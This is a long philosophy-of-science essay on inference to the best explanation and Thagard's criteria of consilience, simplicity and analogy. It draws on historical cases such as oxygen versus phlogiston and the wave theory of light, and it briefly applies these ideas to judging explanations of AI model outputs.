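# Inference to the best explanation, Thagard's criteria, and the judging of explanations of AI behaviour

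## What inference to the best explanation is

Inference to the best explanation is the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the available rivals. Scientists, doctors and detectives reason this way, as do people in everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which uses "abduction" as another name for this inference, gives an everyday example. Someone comes into the kitchen in the morning and finds a plate with breadcrumbs and butter on it, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. She concludes that a housemate got up in the night for a snack and was too tired to clear the table. A burglar might have eaten there, or a housemate might have staged the scene to look like the remains of a snack, but both explanations seem contrived by comparison.

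Philosophers usually write the pattern out as a short argument. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an overview of the literature, sets out two well-known versions that differ only in detail. With the list of candidates made explicit, the steps are these:

1. F is a fact, or a set of facts, that needs explaining.
2. H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ are candidate explanations. Each of them would explain F if it were true.
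3. H₁ would explain F better than any of the others would.
4. Therefore, accept H₁.

In the kitchen example, F is the state of the table, the candidates are the snack, the burglar and the hoax, and the snack is the best explanation. Nineteenth-century astronomers reasoned the same way when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. One possible explanation was that Newton's theory was wrong, but it had succeeded almost everywhere else. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and observers soon found Neptune.

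Each step takes something for granted. One, for example, requires that F need explaining. A fact can be improbable without needing an explanation. Any particular person's winning the lottery is very improbable, but somebody had to win. Cabrera finds no better general test in the literature. He suggests that telling facts that call for an explanation from mere coincidences may be a practical skill that people learn by trial and error.

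To accept a hypothesis as the best explanation, one also has to know which hypotheses it competes with. Gilbert Harman, the philosopher who gave the inference its name, wrote in a later paper, *Competition for Evidential Support*, that the principles for deciding this are obscure. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. For example, a housemate could have had a snack on the same night that a burglar came through the kitchen, but crumbs explained by the snack no longer give much reason to believe in the burglar.

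Philosophers also disagree about how strong a conclusion the last step supports. Some conclude that H₁ is true, others only that it is probably true, or approximately true, or a mixture of the two. The steps are a standard for when an inference is justified, not a description of how people actually think. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, illustrates this with a walker who sees footprints on a beach and infers that somebody passed by. A philosopher may insist that the walker has to rule out the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand, but a walker who has never heard of radioactive decay hasn't done that. Aizawa wants historians to find out case by case which rival explanations a scientist considered. That seems right, because a good reconstruction of an argument is poor evidence that anyone reasoned that way.

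### Deduction and generalisation

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs and this is an A, then this is a B, and no further information can change that as long as the premises hold. The kitchen inference offers no such guarantee. If it turns out that every housemate was away that night, the snack is no longer the best explanation and the observer has to give it up, even though nothing she saw has changed. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can take a conclusion away.

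Generalising from instances doesn't guarantee a true conclusion either, but it relies on frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may expect her to speak both without asking why so many Flemish students are bilingual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an inference inductive in this narrow sense when it appeals only to frequencies, and abductive when it appeals to explanation, whether or not it also appeals to frequencies. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, and infers that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what they have seen, has made an abductive inference from statistical evidence. Harman thought that every justified generalisation rests on an inference of this kind.

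### Peirce's abduction

The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" before the phrase "inference to the best explanation" existed, and he meant something different by it. His 1878 article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, each built from a rule, a case and a result. In his example, the rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. What Peirce then called "hypothesis" infers the case from the rule and the result. The bag holds only white beans and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

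Peirce's later and better-known formula doesn't use the bag example. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If some hypothesis A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is "reason to suspect" A. Unlike the four steps above, this formula doesn't compare A with rival hypotheses, and its conclusion is only a suspicion. The two still look very similar, and many writers have treated them as the same thing.

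Such a suspicion doesn't settle which theory is true, because the same fact can raise it about two incompatible theories. For example, a burning object goes out at once in a vacuum. According to Antoine Lavoisier, burning things combine with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. According to the older phlogiston theory, burning things release a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, which a vacuum also lacks. Either theory makes the fact a matter of course. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, takes this as a sign that Peirce did not mean his formula as a rule for deciding what to believe.

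Most readers of Peirce now think that by abduction he meant coming up with explanatory hypotheses. On a slightly wider reading, given in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), it also covers choosing which hypotheses deserve further scrutiny. Peirce himself caused some of the confusion. He worked on the subject for over fifty years, and late in life he admitted that in his earlier writings he had "more or less mixed up" hypothesis and induction. In modern usage, abduction is another name for inference to the best explanation, and its role is to justify hypotheses. A detective who thinks of the butler as a suspect has performed an abduction in Peirce's sense, but has performed one in the modern sense only after comparing the butler with the other suspects and settling on him.

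### The hypothetico-deductive method and Harman's comparison

Textbooks of scientific method often describe a procedure parallel to Peirce's formula, which philosophers call the hypothetico-deductive method. A scientist guesses a theory T, then deduces from T and background assumptions some consequence E that she can check by observation. If E turns out to be correct, it confirms T. This is a good rough description of what many scientists say they do, though Dellsén notes that the philosophers usually associated with the method did not defend it in quite so bare a form.

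In that bare form it has two problems. The worse one is that it accepts far too many theories. If T implies the evidence, so does "T and X" for any claim X, because adding a claim to a theory never removes any of its consequences. An observation that confirms Newton's mechanics would therefore also confirm Newton's mechanics together with the claim that the moon is hollow. Even a "theory" that combines the observed facts E₁ to Eₘ with the claim that T is false implies all the evidence. So if correct consequences were enough to establish a theory, one could establish both T and a statement that contradicts it.

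The other problem arises with theories that only assign probabilities to events. Suppose a new geological theory gives an earthquake in a certain city next week a probability of 0.1 per cent, while every rival puts it below 0.00001 per cent. If the earthquake happens, that surely supports the new theory, which made it more than ten thousand times as probable as any rival did. But none of the theories implied that the earthquake would happen, so the method has no deduction to use.

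Both cases lack a comparison between hypotheses, which Harman (1965) supplied in *La inferencia a la mejor explicación*, the Spanish version of his paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation". In his account, one starts from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and concludes that it is true. It isn't enough that the hypothesis would explain the evidence, because several hypotheses usually will, and one has to be able to reject the others before the inference is justified.

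On this account, we should reject the hypothesis that adds the hollow moon to plain mechanics, because it is more complicated and explains the evidence no better. The account can also be applied to the earthquake case, at least if one theory explains an event better than another when it makes the event more probable. Harman did not say this himself, but Dellsén offers it as a natural extension of Harman's view.

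In one of Harman's examples, a detective decides that the butler did it because no other story that fits the facts is as plausible or as simple. In another, a scientist infers that atoms exist because they would explain a mass of data. Harman also argued that when we believe a witness, we first infer that he says what he does because he believes it, and then that he believes it because he saw it happen. We lose confidence in the testimony if another explanation for it turns up, for instance that the witness has a lot to gain from being believed.

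### What counts as an explanation

The theory generally does not begin by defining "explanation", because philosophers of science have argued for decades without agreeing on a definition. Cabrera counts more than half a dozen accounts. In one family of accounts, explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature. In another, it means giving the event's causes. A third takes explanation to be unification, which means bringing many facts under few patterns. Wesley Salmon, who defended a causal account, objected that inference to the best explanation has no clear meaning until this dispute is settled.

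Peter Lipton, who wrote a book-length defence of the inference, replied that people can use explanations as a guide to what to believe before anyone has a correct theory of explanation, just as they use the grammar of their language to understand one another although hardly any of them could state its rules. To use the schema, people only have to be able to compare the explanations they have and to tell when a hypothesis would explain the facts rather than merely imply them (every claim implies itself, for example, but doesn't explain itself). Lipton's reply seems fair for everyday matters and most of chemistry, where people share those judgements. It is weaker where they don't, as in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). When asked why a chatbot gave a wrong answer, one person will describe the text it learned from, another the calculation inside it, and a third the purpose that the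 answer seems to serve.

### Explanations by AI models and of them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training. Its developers run an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on examples, rather than writing down rules. Most current models are neural networks, in which the numbers set the strength of the connections between many simple units. Each unit combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text piece by piece, which lets it answer questions and write essays and explanations. Because people don't choose the numbers by hand, they can't simply look up why a model gave a particular answer.

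Suppose a doctor gives a language model a patient's notes and the model answers that the patient has pneumonia. There may then be three different explanations to consider, and they are easy to confuse.

The model may write that pneumonia accounts for the patient's fever and cough. This explains something in the world, and it competes with bronchitis and influenza as a physician's diagnosis would. It is correct if the patient has pneumonia and the pneumonia is causing the symptoms, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

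The doctor may then ask the model why it answered "pneumonia", and the model may write that it did so because of the crackling sounds in the patient's chest. The fact to be explained is now the model's own answer. The explanation can be false even if the patient has pneumonia and crackling lungs, because the answer may have depended on something else in the notes.

Researchers may explain the same answer. They might delete the word "smoker" from the notes, see the answer change to "bronchitis", and conclude that the word had made the difference. Or they might use mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal workings inside it. For example, they might find a group of units that responds to mentions of smoking and show that the answer changes when they switch those units off.

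The model's account of itself and the researchers' account explain the same fact, so both belong on the same list of candidates. Like the snack and the burglar, they can compete without contradicting each other, since the crackling and the word "smoker" may both have contributed to the answer. The schema's first step also matters here, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a strange answer that never recurs may be a fluke with no interesting explanation.

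Faithfulness is how far an explanation of an AI model matches the process that produced the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "The chest sounds decided it" is highly plausible because doctors often give reasons like that. Harman's treatment of the witness applies fairly well here. Anyone who takes the sentence at face value infers that the model wrote it because the chest sounds did produce the answer. The rival explanation is that the model wrote it because medical texts are full of such sentences. We would expect the same words in either case, so we can't tell from the words alone which explanation is right.

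### The gap in Harman's account

To choose between those two explanations, or any others, we need to know what makes one explanation better than another. Harman addressed this in a single sentence, saying he expected the judgement to depend on, among other things, how simple and how plausible a hypothesis is, how much it explains, and whether it is ad hoc, meaning tailored to the facts it is supposed to explain. By "plausible" he presumably meant credible given what we already know, which is different from convincing to a reader. He granted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but said he would not discuss it further.

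Harman had some excuse for giving only a list, as his paper was mainly about generalisation. But the schema depends on the comparison in its third step, and a list like this cannot settle that comparison. *Inferring and Explaining* objects that the list is incomplete, that every item on it is vague, and that the items can conflict. A physician faces such a conflict when one disease would explain most of a patient's symptoms and two diseases together would explain all of them, since the single disease is simpler but the pair explains more. Harman gave no weights, and Aizawa observes that nothing Harman wrote rules out weights that vary between contexts or between scientists. Two people could therefore follow the schema exactly, with the same evidence and the same candidates, and accept different hypotheses.

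In *A melhor explicação*, the Portuguese version of his paper "The Best Explanation: Criteria for Theory Choice", the Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard (1978) called this gap the main weakness of the view that Harman and others had defended. The philosopher Keith Lehrer had already declared the search for a useful analysis of "best explanation" hopeless. Thagard tried to find one by studying how scientists had argued for their theories. He drew three criteria from the arguments of Darwin, Lavoisier and the physicists who defended the wave theory of light: explanatory breadth, simplicity and analogy.

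## Thagard's three criteria: breadth, simplicity and analogy

Thagard used "criterion" to mean a standard that scientists weigh against other standards when they judge a hypothesis. He did not claim that the best explanation must meet all three criteria, or that meeting them is enough. His historical cases all concern theories that were eventually accepted, so a reader who doubts one of the criteria can check how much it counted in those theories' favour.

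### Consilience

Thagard calls explanatory breadth "consilience", a word he borrowed from William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian and philosopher of science. Roughly, a theory is consilient if it explains at least two classes of facts, and more consilient than a rival if it explains more classes. Davey (2023), in *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation*, still cites this idea as a noteworthy attempt to say what makes one explanation better than another.

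A theory rarely explains anything on its own, so the exact definition has four ingredients:

- T, the theory, is a set of hypotheses {H₁, …, Hₘ}.
- A is a set of auxiliary hypotheses {A₁, …, Aₙ}. These are assumptions outside the core theory that a scientist adds to explain one fact or a narrow set of facts.
- C is a set of conditions {C₁, …, Cⱼ} that everyone already accepts.
- F is a set of classes of facts {F₁, …, Fₖ}.

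T is consilient if and only if, together with A and C, it explains the facts in at least two of these classes. In Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, T is the theory that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. C might include the fact that a chemist heated tin in a sealed jar. The classes of facts include combustion and calcination, in which a heated metal turns into a powdery "calx".

To compare two theories, write F(T₁) for the set of classes that T₁ explains and F(T₂) for the set that T₂ explains. Thagard offers a choice of definitions:

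- Counting: T₁ is more consilient than T₂ if and only if F(T₁) has more members than F(T₂).
- Inclusion: T₁ is more consilient than T₂ if and only if F(T₂) is a proper subset of F(T₁). In other words, T₁ explains every class that T₂ explains and at least one more.

A theory that explains everything its rival does and more also explains a greater number of facts, but a theory can explain more facts than its rival without explaining all the same ones. Oxygen and phlogiston are an example. Both theories explained combustion and calcination. Lavoisier's oxygen theory also explained why a burning body gains weight and why the surrounding air loses the same amount, facts that phlogiston theorists had mostly ignored. But as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn points out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much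 more than their ores do. It held that all metals contain phlogiston, which gives them their common properties. Lavoisier's theory offered no alternative explanation for the resemblance.

On a simplified tally, the oxygen theory explains four classes of facts (combustion, calcination, the body's gain in weight and the air's loss) and the phlogiston theory explains three (combustion, calcination and the similarity of metals). The oxygen theory is therefore broader if breadth means the number of classes explained. If the broader theory must explain everything its rival does and more, neither qualifies, because each explains something the other does not.

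When the definitions disagree, Thagard would prefer the theory that explains the most important facts, or else turn to the other criteria. He accepts that a theory may deserve to replace its rival even though some of the rival's explanations are lost. But neither definition helps to decide which facts are important. Kuhn thought that chemists could disagree about whether the weights or the likeness of metals mattered more without breaking any rule of good science, and that seems right for the chemists of Lavoisier's time.

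### What counts as a class of facts

Oxygen's lead in that tally depends on counting the body's gain in weight and the air's loss as separate classes. They look like two sides of one exchange, and if they form a single class, the two theories tie at three classes each. One can therefore object that the classes are arbitrary, and that a supporter of either theory could make it win by splitting some classes and merging others.

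Thagard admits that he has no precise method for telling classes apart. He calls the problem pragmatic, meaning that it concerns how scientists organise their facts at a particular time. Newton and Huygens held opposite theories of light, but both treated reflection and refraction as separate subjects. The distributions of finches and tortoises in the Galápagos Islands would probably count as one class, since both concern where species live within the same islands. If Darwin had had some reason to expect the finches to be distributed very differently from the tortoises, they might have counted as two. Rival theorists usually work in the same period and sort facts the same way, so neither can choose the sorting that favours their own theory.

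This reply deals with cheating, but agreement between rivals doesn't show that their shared classes have anything to do with truth. The Galápagos example suggests a better answer. Two sets of facts belong to different classes if, without the theory, knowing one would give little reason to expect the other. This comes close to a probabilistic definition of breadth. On this test, the two weight changes form one class for anyone who already believes that matter is conserved, and the oxygen theory loses its advantage. But the test depends on background knowledge, and a young field may have too little of it to tell which facts to expect together.

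Scientists may also disagree about which facts need explaining. Before Darwin, naturalists believed that species could vary only within a definite limit. Darwin's study of breeding undermined that belief, so the supposed limit no longer counted in favour of the view that God had created each species separately. Facts can also become more important to explain. Phlogiston theorists could neglect the gain in weight while nobody had a better account of it, but once Lavoisier explained it, they had to explain it too.

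In this scheme, the variety of the facts explained matters much more than their number. Thagard takes an example from Peirce, in which someone infers that a man is a Catholic priest because this would explain why he knows Latin, wears a black suit with a white collar, and is celibate. Listing the black left leg and the black right leg of his trousers as two further facts would not strengthen the inference. Thagard doubts that anyone will find a purely formal definition of variety, because variety depends on what people already know about the things in question.

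The same point applies to simple generalisations. To find out whether all ravens are black, it is better to look at a modest number of ravens from different continents and climates than at every raven in Ontario. A physicist testing Snell's law, which describes how light bends on entering water or glass, will try different substances and temperatures but won't repeat the measurement in London and New York. Thagard treats this variety as a kind of consilience. He considers this an advantage of his account over the hypothetico-deductive method, which doesn't distinguish a varied set of correct predictions from a monotonous one. Varied evidence also helps to eliminate rival hypotheses, as Wesley Salmon had argued, since a rival that fits the ravens of Ontario may fail elsewhere.

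### Consilience over time

The definitions so far describe what Thagard calls static consilience, which takes the total evidence as given. Whewell was more interested in what a theory explains after it has been proposed. He thought the evidence for a theory much stronger when it explains facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind. Thagard calls this dynamic consilience, which a theory has at a given time if it explains more classes of facts by then than it did when first proposed.

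Suppose one theory explains five classes of facts, and its author designed it to explain all five. A rival also explains five, but its author had only two of them in mind. The theories have equal static consilience, but the rival has more dynamic consilience. It seems right to give the rival some credit, because its author could not have tailored it to facts they were not thinking about.

A successful prediction can be a sign of dynamic consilience, provided that the theory also explains the event it predicts. The prediction matters more when it concerns a kind of thing the theory had not already explained. One more accurate prediction of the position of Mars would have added little to the consilience of Newton's mechanics. Edmond Halley's prediction that a comet would return added much more, because it extended the theory's success to a different kind of object.

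Thagard distinguishes two ways in which a theory can come to explain more. In conservative dynamic consilience, the theory explains further facts while T and A stay the same. For example, the physicist Thomas Young applied his existing law of interference, according to which light waves can reinforce or cancel one another, to some newly discovered effects of polarised light. In radical dynamic consilience, scientists change T or A to explain the new facts. Augustin Fresnel did this when he explained polarisation by supposing that light waves vibrate across their direction of travel, like waves along a rope. Earlier wave theorists had supposed that light waves vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound waves do.

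Radical changes to a theory are risky because a scientist can explain almost any fact by adding an assumption just for that purpose. Thagard therefore requires the modified theory to explain further kinds of facts without more modification. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had made a similar demand when he distinguished research programmes that progress from those that scientists only patch.

A theory with enough adjustable assumptions could explain any fact, and would therefore be maximally consilient by the definitions above. Lavoisier accused the phlogiston theory of this kind of flexibility, and critics have often accused psychoanalysis of it. Thagard rejects the possible remedy of requiring a good theory to specify some facts it could not explain, because that requirement is too easy to meet. Psychoanalysis does not explain the price of gold, for example, but this does not count in its favour.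 He prefers to let a theory adjust to anomalies and to count the adjustments against it under other criteria, mainly simplicity.

Darwin's case against separate creation is a good test of this. *On the Origin of Species* lists many facts that natural selection explains, such as the useless teeth of unborn calves and the shrivelled wings that some beetles have under wing-covers that cannot open. The philosopher of science John Norton notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation: Examples* (2018), a draft chapter that re-examines several of Thagard's cases, that Darwin called such facts "utterly inexplicable" on the theory of creation. They are inexplicable only if we assume that the creator gives living things no useless parts. Without that assumption, a believer in creation can reply to any fact that God wished it so. Darwin's answer, which doesn't depend on counting facts, was that this reply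 only restates the fact. He seems to have been right, because a hypothesis that would fit any beetle doesn't explain why beetles are as they are.

### Simplicity and auxiliary hypotheses

A theory T explains a fact with the help of a set of conditions, C, and usually a set of auxiliary hypotheses, A. For Thagard, the simplicity of T depends on the size and nature of A. The conditions in C don't make T less simple, because everyone accepts them anyway.

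He illustrates this with the theory of light that Christiaan Huygens published in 1690. Its core claims were that light consists of waves in the ether, a substance Huygens took to fill all space, and that every particle a wave reaches becomes the centre of a new wave. To explain Snell's law, Huygens also assumed that light travels more slowly in denser materials. To explain Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two and bends one part irregularly, he assumed that some of the waves inside it are slightly flattened or stretched spheres. Both assumptions were auxiliary hypotheses. They did not belong in C, because there was no independent evidence for them at the time, or in T, because each helped to explain only one class of facts.

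Newton's rival theory, in which light is a stream of particles, needed more special assumptions. When a lens rests on a flat sheet of glass, coloured rings appear around the point of contact. Newton explained them by "fits of easy transmission and reflection", meaning that light alternates between a tendency to pass through surfaces and a tendency to bounce off them. To explain how light behaves in a crystal called Iceland spar, he supposed that rays have sides. Whewell, whom Norton quotes, complained that no other phenomena supported the fits, and that Newton had then added another special assumption to explain the crystal. Fresnel made much the same complaint.

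Young's law of interference explains the coloured rings at least as well as Newton's fits do, and it also explains the fringes of light and dark around shadows. Thagard therefore counts it as part of the wave theory (T) rather than as an auxiliary hypothesis (A). Because this classification depends on how much a hypothesis explains, breadth and simplicity are not fully independent. If a hypothesis introduced to explain a single fact later explains several others, the theory becomes both broader and simpler.

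Comparing two theories for simplicity means comparing the auxiliary hypotheses that each needs to explain the same facts. Counting the hypotheses doesn't work, because anyone can combine a set of any size into one hypothesis by joining its members with "and". For example, "light has fits" and "rays have sides" can be combined into "light has fits and rays have sides". The inclusion test doesn't work either, since the two sets may have no members in common.

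Thagard concludes that theories have to be compared qualitatively, one class of facts at a time. The two theories of light were about equal on refraction until the middle of the nineteenth century, because Huygens had to assume that light slows down in water, Newton had to assume that it speeds up, and nobody could yet measure which was true. The wave theory did better on the coloured rings, because Newton needed the fits and Young needed nothing that he wasn't already using elsewhere. Careful historians using this method could still disagree about whether one large assumption is worse than two small ones.

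### When a hypothesis is ad hoc

Thagard calls a hypothesis ad hoc if it explains only the facts it was introduced to explain. Nearly every new auxiliary hypothesis is ad hoc at first, so he does not object to adding one. He considers a hypothesis objectionable only if later research finds neither further facts that it helps to explain nor more direct evidence for it. He also doesn't count an assumption against a theory if rival theories share it.

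Around 1850, 160 years after Huygens made his assumption about the speed of light, Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault confirmed it by finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The hypothesis that Neptune existed, which Gershman (2019) calls a classic example of an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis, took less time to confirm.

Other such hypotheses never improved. By the later nineteenth century, experiments had shown that light travels at the same speed through empty space whatever its source. This was a problem for the particle theory, because different sources should emit particles at different speeds and the gravity of a large star should slow them down. The physicist François Arago suggested that light particles might travel at many speeds but human eyes can see only those that travel at one of them. Norton describes this suggestion as desperate.

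In hindsight, Neptune was a good hypothesis and Arago's was a bad one, but at the time both proposed something unobserved to save a respected theory from one fact that didn't fit. Thagard's account of ad hocness seems correct as history, but it can often be applied only too late to help someone who has to choose between theories today. That person can at least ask whether the hypothesis can be checked apart from the fact it was meant to explain, as Neptune could be because astronomers knew where to point a telescope.

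### Negative weight and Norton's objection

The best-known auxiliary hypothesis in Thagard's paper is that phlogiston has negative weight. Some phlogiston theorists proposed this to explain why a metal gets heavier when it burns, even though burning was supposed to release phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory explained the gain without any such assumption, and Thagard concludes that it was simpler and therefore the better explanation.

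Norton doubts that simplicity, or any other explanatory virtue, decided between the oxygen and phlogiston theories. The two chemistries were largely mirror images. If one thinks of phlogiston as "anti-oxygen", then wherever Lavoisier has a metal combining with oxygen, his opponents have it releasing anti-oxygen, and almost any reaction in one theory translates into a reaction in the other. On his account, neither theory explained the reactions much better than the other. The background fact that matter has weight counted against phlogiston instead, because it contradicts the idea of a material substance with negative weight.

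He draws a similar lesson from his other cases, that a theory generally wins because its rivals fail. The rivals either contradict the evidence or take on what he calls evidential debt, meaning they need assumptions that nobody has yet supported. The particle theory of light did both, since it predicted the wrong speed of light in water and needed the fits.

Norton is probably right that contradictions with experiment mattered more than Thagard allows. But evidential debt is very close to Thagard's idea of a lack of simplicity, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem. The phlogiston case is also less clear-cut than Norton makes it. He admits in a footnote that Lavoisier's own table of elements included caloric, the supposed matter of heat, although nobody had detected any weight in it. If chemists could accept a substance with no detectable weight, it wasn't quite settled that all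 matter is heavy. Part of the problem with negative weight was surely that it explained only one thing.

### Economy of entities

Many people think a theory is simple if it posits few kinds of things. They often cite Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities without necessity. Lavoisier appealed to something like this when he observed that chemistry could do without phlogiston.

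Thagard gives this kind of economy only a secondary place. Occam's razor forbids only unnecessary entities, and an entity is unnecessary only if scientists can explain the same range of facts without it and without adding many auxiliary hypotheses. On Thagard's reading, Lavoisier first showed that the oxygen theory was broader and needed fewer special assumptions, and it followed that nobody had to believe in phlogiston. If an extra entity makes a theory broader or reduces the number of auxiliary hypotheses it needs, Thagard does not count the entity against the theory.

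The history of light partly supports him. Newton's theory needed only particles, while the wave theory required an ether that filled the universe. In the 1870s the physicist John Tyndall recalled that David Brewster, a pioneer of optics, had objected to the ether because he could not think the creator guilty of "so clumsy a contrivance". Most physicists accepted it anyway because the wave theory explained so much. But physicists later gave up the ether, and Brewster's suspicion that it was a lot to assume looks better now than it did to his colleagues.

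Thagard also judges a theory's basic postulates by whether each one helps to explain several kinds of facts, not by how many there are. This is consistent with his treatment of A, since anyone can join postulates into one sentence as easily as they can join auxiliary hypotheses.

### Analogy

The last criterion, analogy, favours explanations that resemble ones scientists already accept. Darwin compared natural selection with the work of breeders, both to introduce his theory and to give a reason to believe it. Huygens, Young and Fresnel compared light with sound. It isn't immediately obvious why such comparisons should make an explanation better.

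Textbooks usually present an argument from analogy in this form:

1. A has the properties P, Q, R and S.
2. B has the properties P, Q and R.
3. Therefore, B has the property S.

Here A might be sound and B might be light. Both reflect from surfaces, for example, and sound consists of waves, so light does too. But A and B will also differ. Sound goes round corners, while light generally travels in straight lines, a difference that Huygens discussed and that Newton used as an objection to the wave theory all his life. Domestic breeding, unlike natural selection, involves an intelligent breeder. If B lacks some of A's other properties, it may lack S too, and we can't tell from the argument whether a given difference matters.

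Thagard's repair brings in explanation:

1. A and B both have P, Q and R.
2. In A's case, S explains why A has P, Q and R.
3. Therefore, S is a promising explanation of why B has P, Q and R.

The conclusion is weaker, because it doesn't follow that B actually has S. But the argument now gives some reason to connect S with the shared properties. In Darwin's case, A is domestic animals and B is wild ones. Domestic breeds fall into groups of similar varieties, and their features suit some purpose, because breeders select the animals whose variations they want and breed from them. Wild species also fall into groups of similar forms, with features that suit their way of life, so some process of selection is a promising explanation there too. Wild species have no breeder, but that no longer defeats the argument. Darwin only had to say what does the selecting instead, and his answer was the struggle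 for survival.

Analogy can therefore suggest a hypothesis and also add support to one already suggested. The philosopher N. R. Hanson had argued that discovery has a logic of its own, in which scientists reason about what type of hypothesis is likely to succeed. Thagard replies that calling a hypothesis the right type means saying that it resembles successful hypotheses elsewhere, which is also a reason to accept it. If Thagard is right, Peirce's abduction and the modern kind overlap more than their definitions imply.

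Thagard also thinks that a familiar model improves an explanation by increasing understanding. The theory that a gas consists of moving particles, for example, benefits from the comparison with billiard balls. He claims only that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it uses mechanisms, entities or concepts that established explanations already use. He does not think that explaining always means reducing the strange to the familiar, since physicists explain things using positrons and black holes.

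### Whether familiarity is a sign of truth

The obvious objection to the analogy criterion is that nature need not work in familiar ways. Thagard goes from the claim that familiar explanations give more understanding to the claim that we have more reason to accept them, without arguing separately for the second claim. The comparison of light with sound was right that light is a wave, but it was misleading about how the waves vibrate. It also encouraged physicists to believe in the ether, because sound needs something to travel through.

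The repaired argument can also support both sides. Darwin observed that it is hard to avoid comparing the eye with a telescope. Human intelligence explains why a telescope has lenses in the right places, and the eye does too, so by Thagard's schema intelligent design is a promising explanation of the eye. Darwin asked whether this inference might be "presumptuous", since a creator need not have powers like ours. This is a fair doubt, but a similar one applies to comparing nature with breeders.

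In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton accepts that scientists appeal to criteria such as simplicity and explanatory power, but argues that these stand in for background facts, which provide the actual evidence. Applied to analogy, this means that the likeness between breeding and nature is evidence because wild animals also vary and pass on their variations. The likeness between eyes and telescopes is weaker evidence because nobody knows of a designer at work on eyes. This seems the best defence of analogy, but it makes familiarity itself irrelevant. A familiar mechanism deserves extra credit only where there is independent reason to think it could be operating in the new case.

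### Kuhn's five values and Keas's twelve virtues

Other philosophers have drawn up their own lists, which overlap considerably, as *Theoretical virtues, truth and the epistemic aim of scientific theorizing* notes. Kuhn, replying to critics who accused him of making the choice between theories a matter of "mob psychology", named five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) sorts twelve virtues into four classes: evidential, coherential, aesthetic and diachronic. Diachronic virtues take time to show. The table shows roughly how Thagard's criteria correspond to Kuhn's and Keas's.

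| Thagard | Kuhn | Keas |
|---|---|---|
| Static consilience | Scope | Unification |
| Dynamic consilience | Scope, fruitfulness | Durability, fruitfulness |
| Simplicity (few auxiliary hypotheses) | No close match | Internal coherence |
| Analogy | No close match | No close match |
| No separate criterion | Accuracy | Evidential accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth |
| No separate criterion | Consistency | Internal consistency, universal coherence |

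The word "simplicity" means something different to each of them. For Kuhn, a simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated, which is closer to Thagard's consilience. For Keas, a simple theory explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content. He deals with ad hoc hypotheses under internal coherence, which is a matter of how well the parts of a theory belong together. (Beauty and practical applicability, which are also on his list, have no counterpart in Thagard.)

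Even one sense of simplicity can be hard to apply. Kuhn compares Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy with Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Copernicus's system was simpler for the broad features of planetary motion, because it needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which is what astronomers did in practice, took about the same amount of work in both systems.

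The main omission from Thagard's list is consistency with what people already have good reason to believe. On Norton's account of the phlogiston dispute, the idea that phlogiston has negative weight lacked this virtue. Copernicus's theory lacked it too, since a moving earth contradicted the physics of his day, including its explanation of how stones fall. Yet Copernicus was right, so adding consistency to the list would not have made the choice easier. Analogy is in a way a milder form of the same criterion. It favors new explanations that resemble the accepted ones, while consistency requires only that they not contradict them.

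### Why there are no weights

Breadth and simplicity conflict whenever a theory needs an extra hypothesis to explain an extra class of facts. Darwin's theory explained a huge range of facts, but Norton describes two large assumptions that it needed but lacked evidence for. The first was that the earth was old enough for natural selection to have produced modern species, which the physicist William Thomson denied. The second was that intermediate forms had once existed where naturalists could find only gaps. The eye was especially difficult, and Darwin asked readers who were convinced by the rest of his book to accept that natural selection had produced it too. Whether they should have agreed depends on how much unsupported assumption a given amount of breadth can justify, and Thagard's criteria include no rule for deciding this.

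Analogy can conflict with both breadth and simplicity. If known mechanisms cannot explain all the phenomena, the broadest theory with the fewest special assumptions may not resemble any earlier theory. Quantum mechanics, for example, explains the frequencies of light that atoms emit, magnetism and the solid state of matter. Thagard considers it more consilient than any rival, but it would have done badly if judged by its similarity to familiar theories.

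Keas's definitions avoid such conflicts by holding one thing fixed. A theory is simpler if it explains the same facts with less content, and it unifies more if it explains more kinds of facts with the same amount of content. These definitions are clear, but they don't apply when a theory explains more by assuming more, which is usually the case in hard choices. Keas gives an example of scientists settling a conflict without a formula. For decades many geologists resisted the idea that continents move because nobody could say what moved them. In the late 1960s they widely accepted it because of new evidence from the sea floor, although they still had no adequate mechanism.

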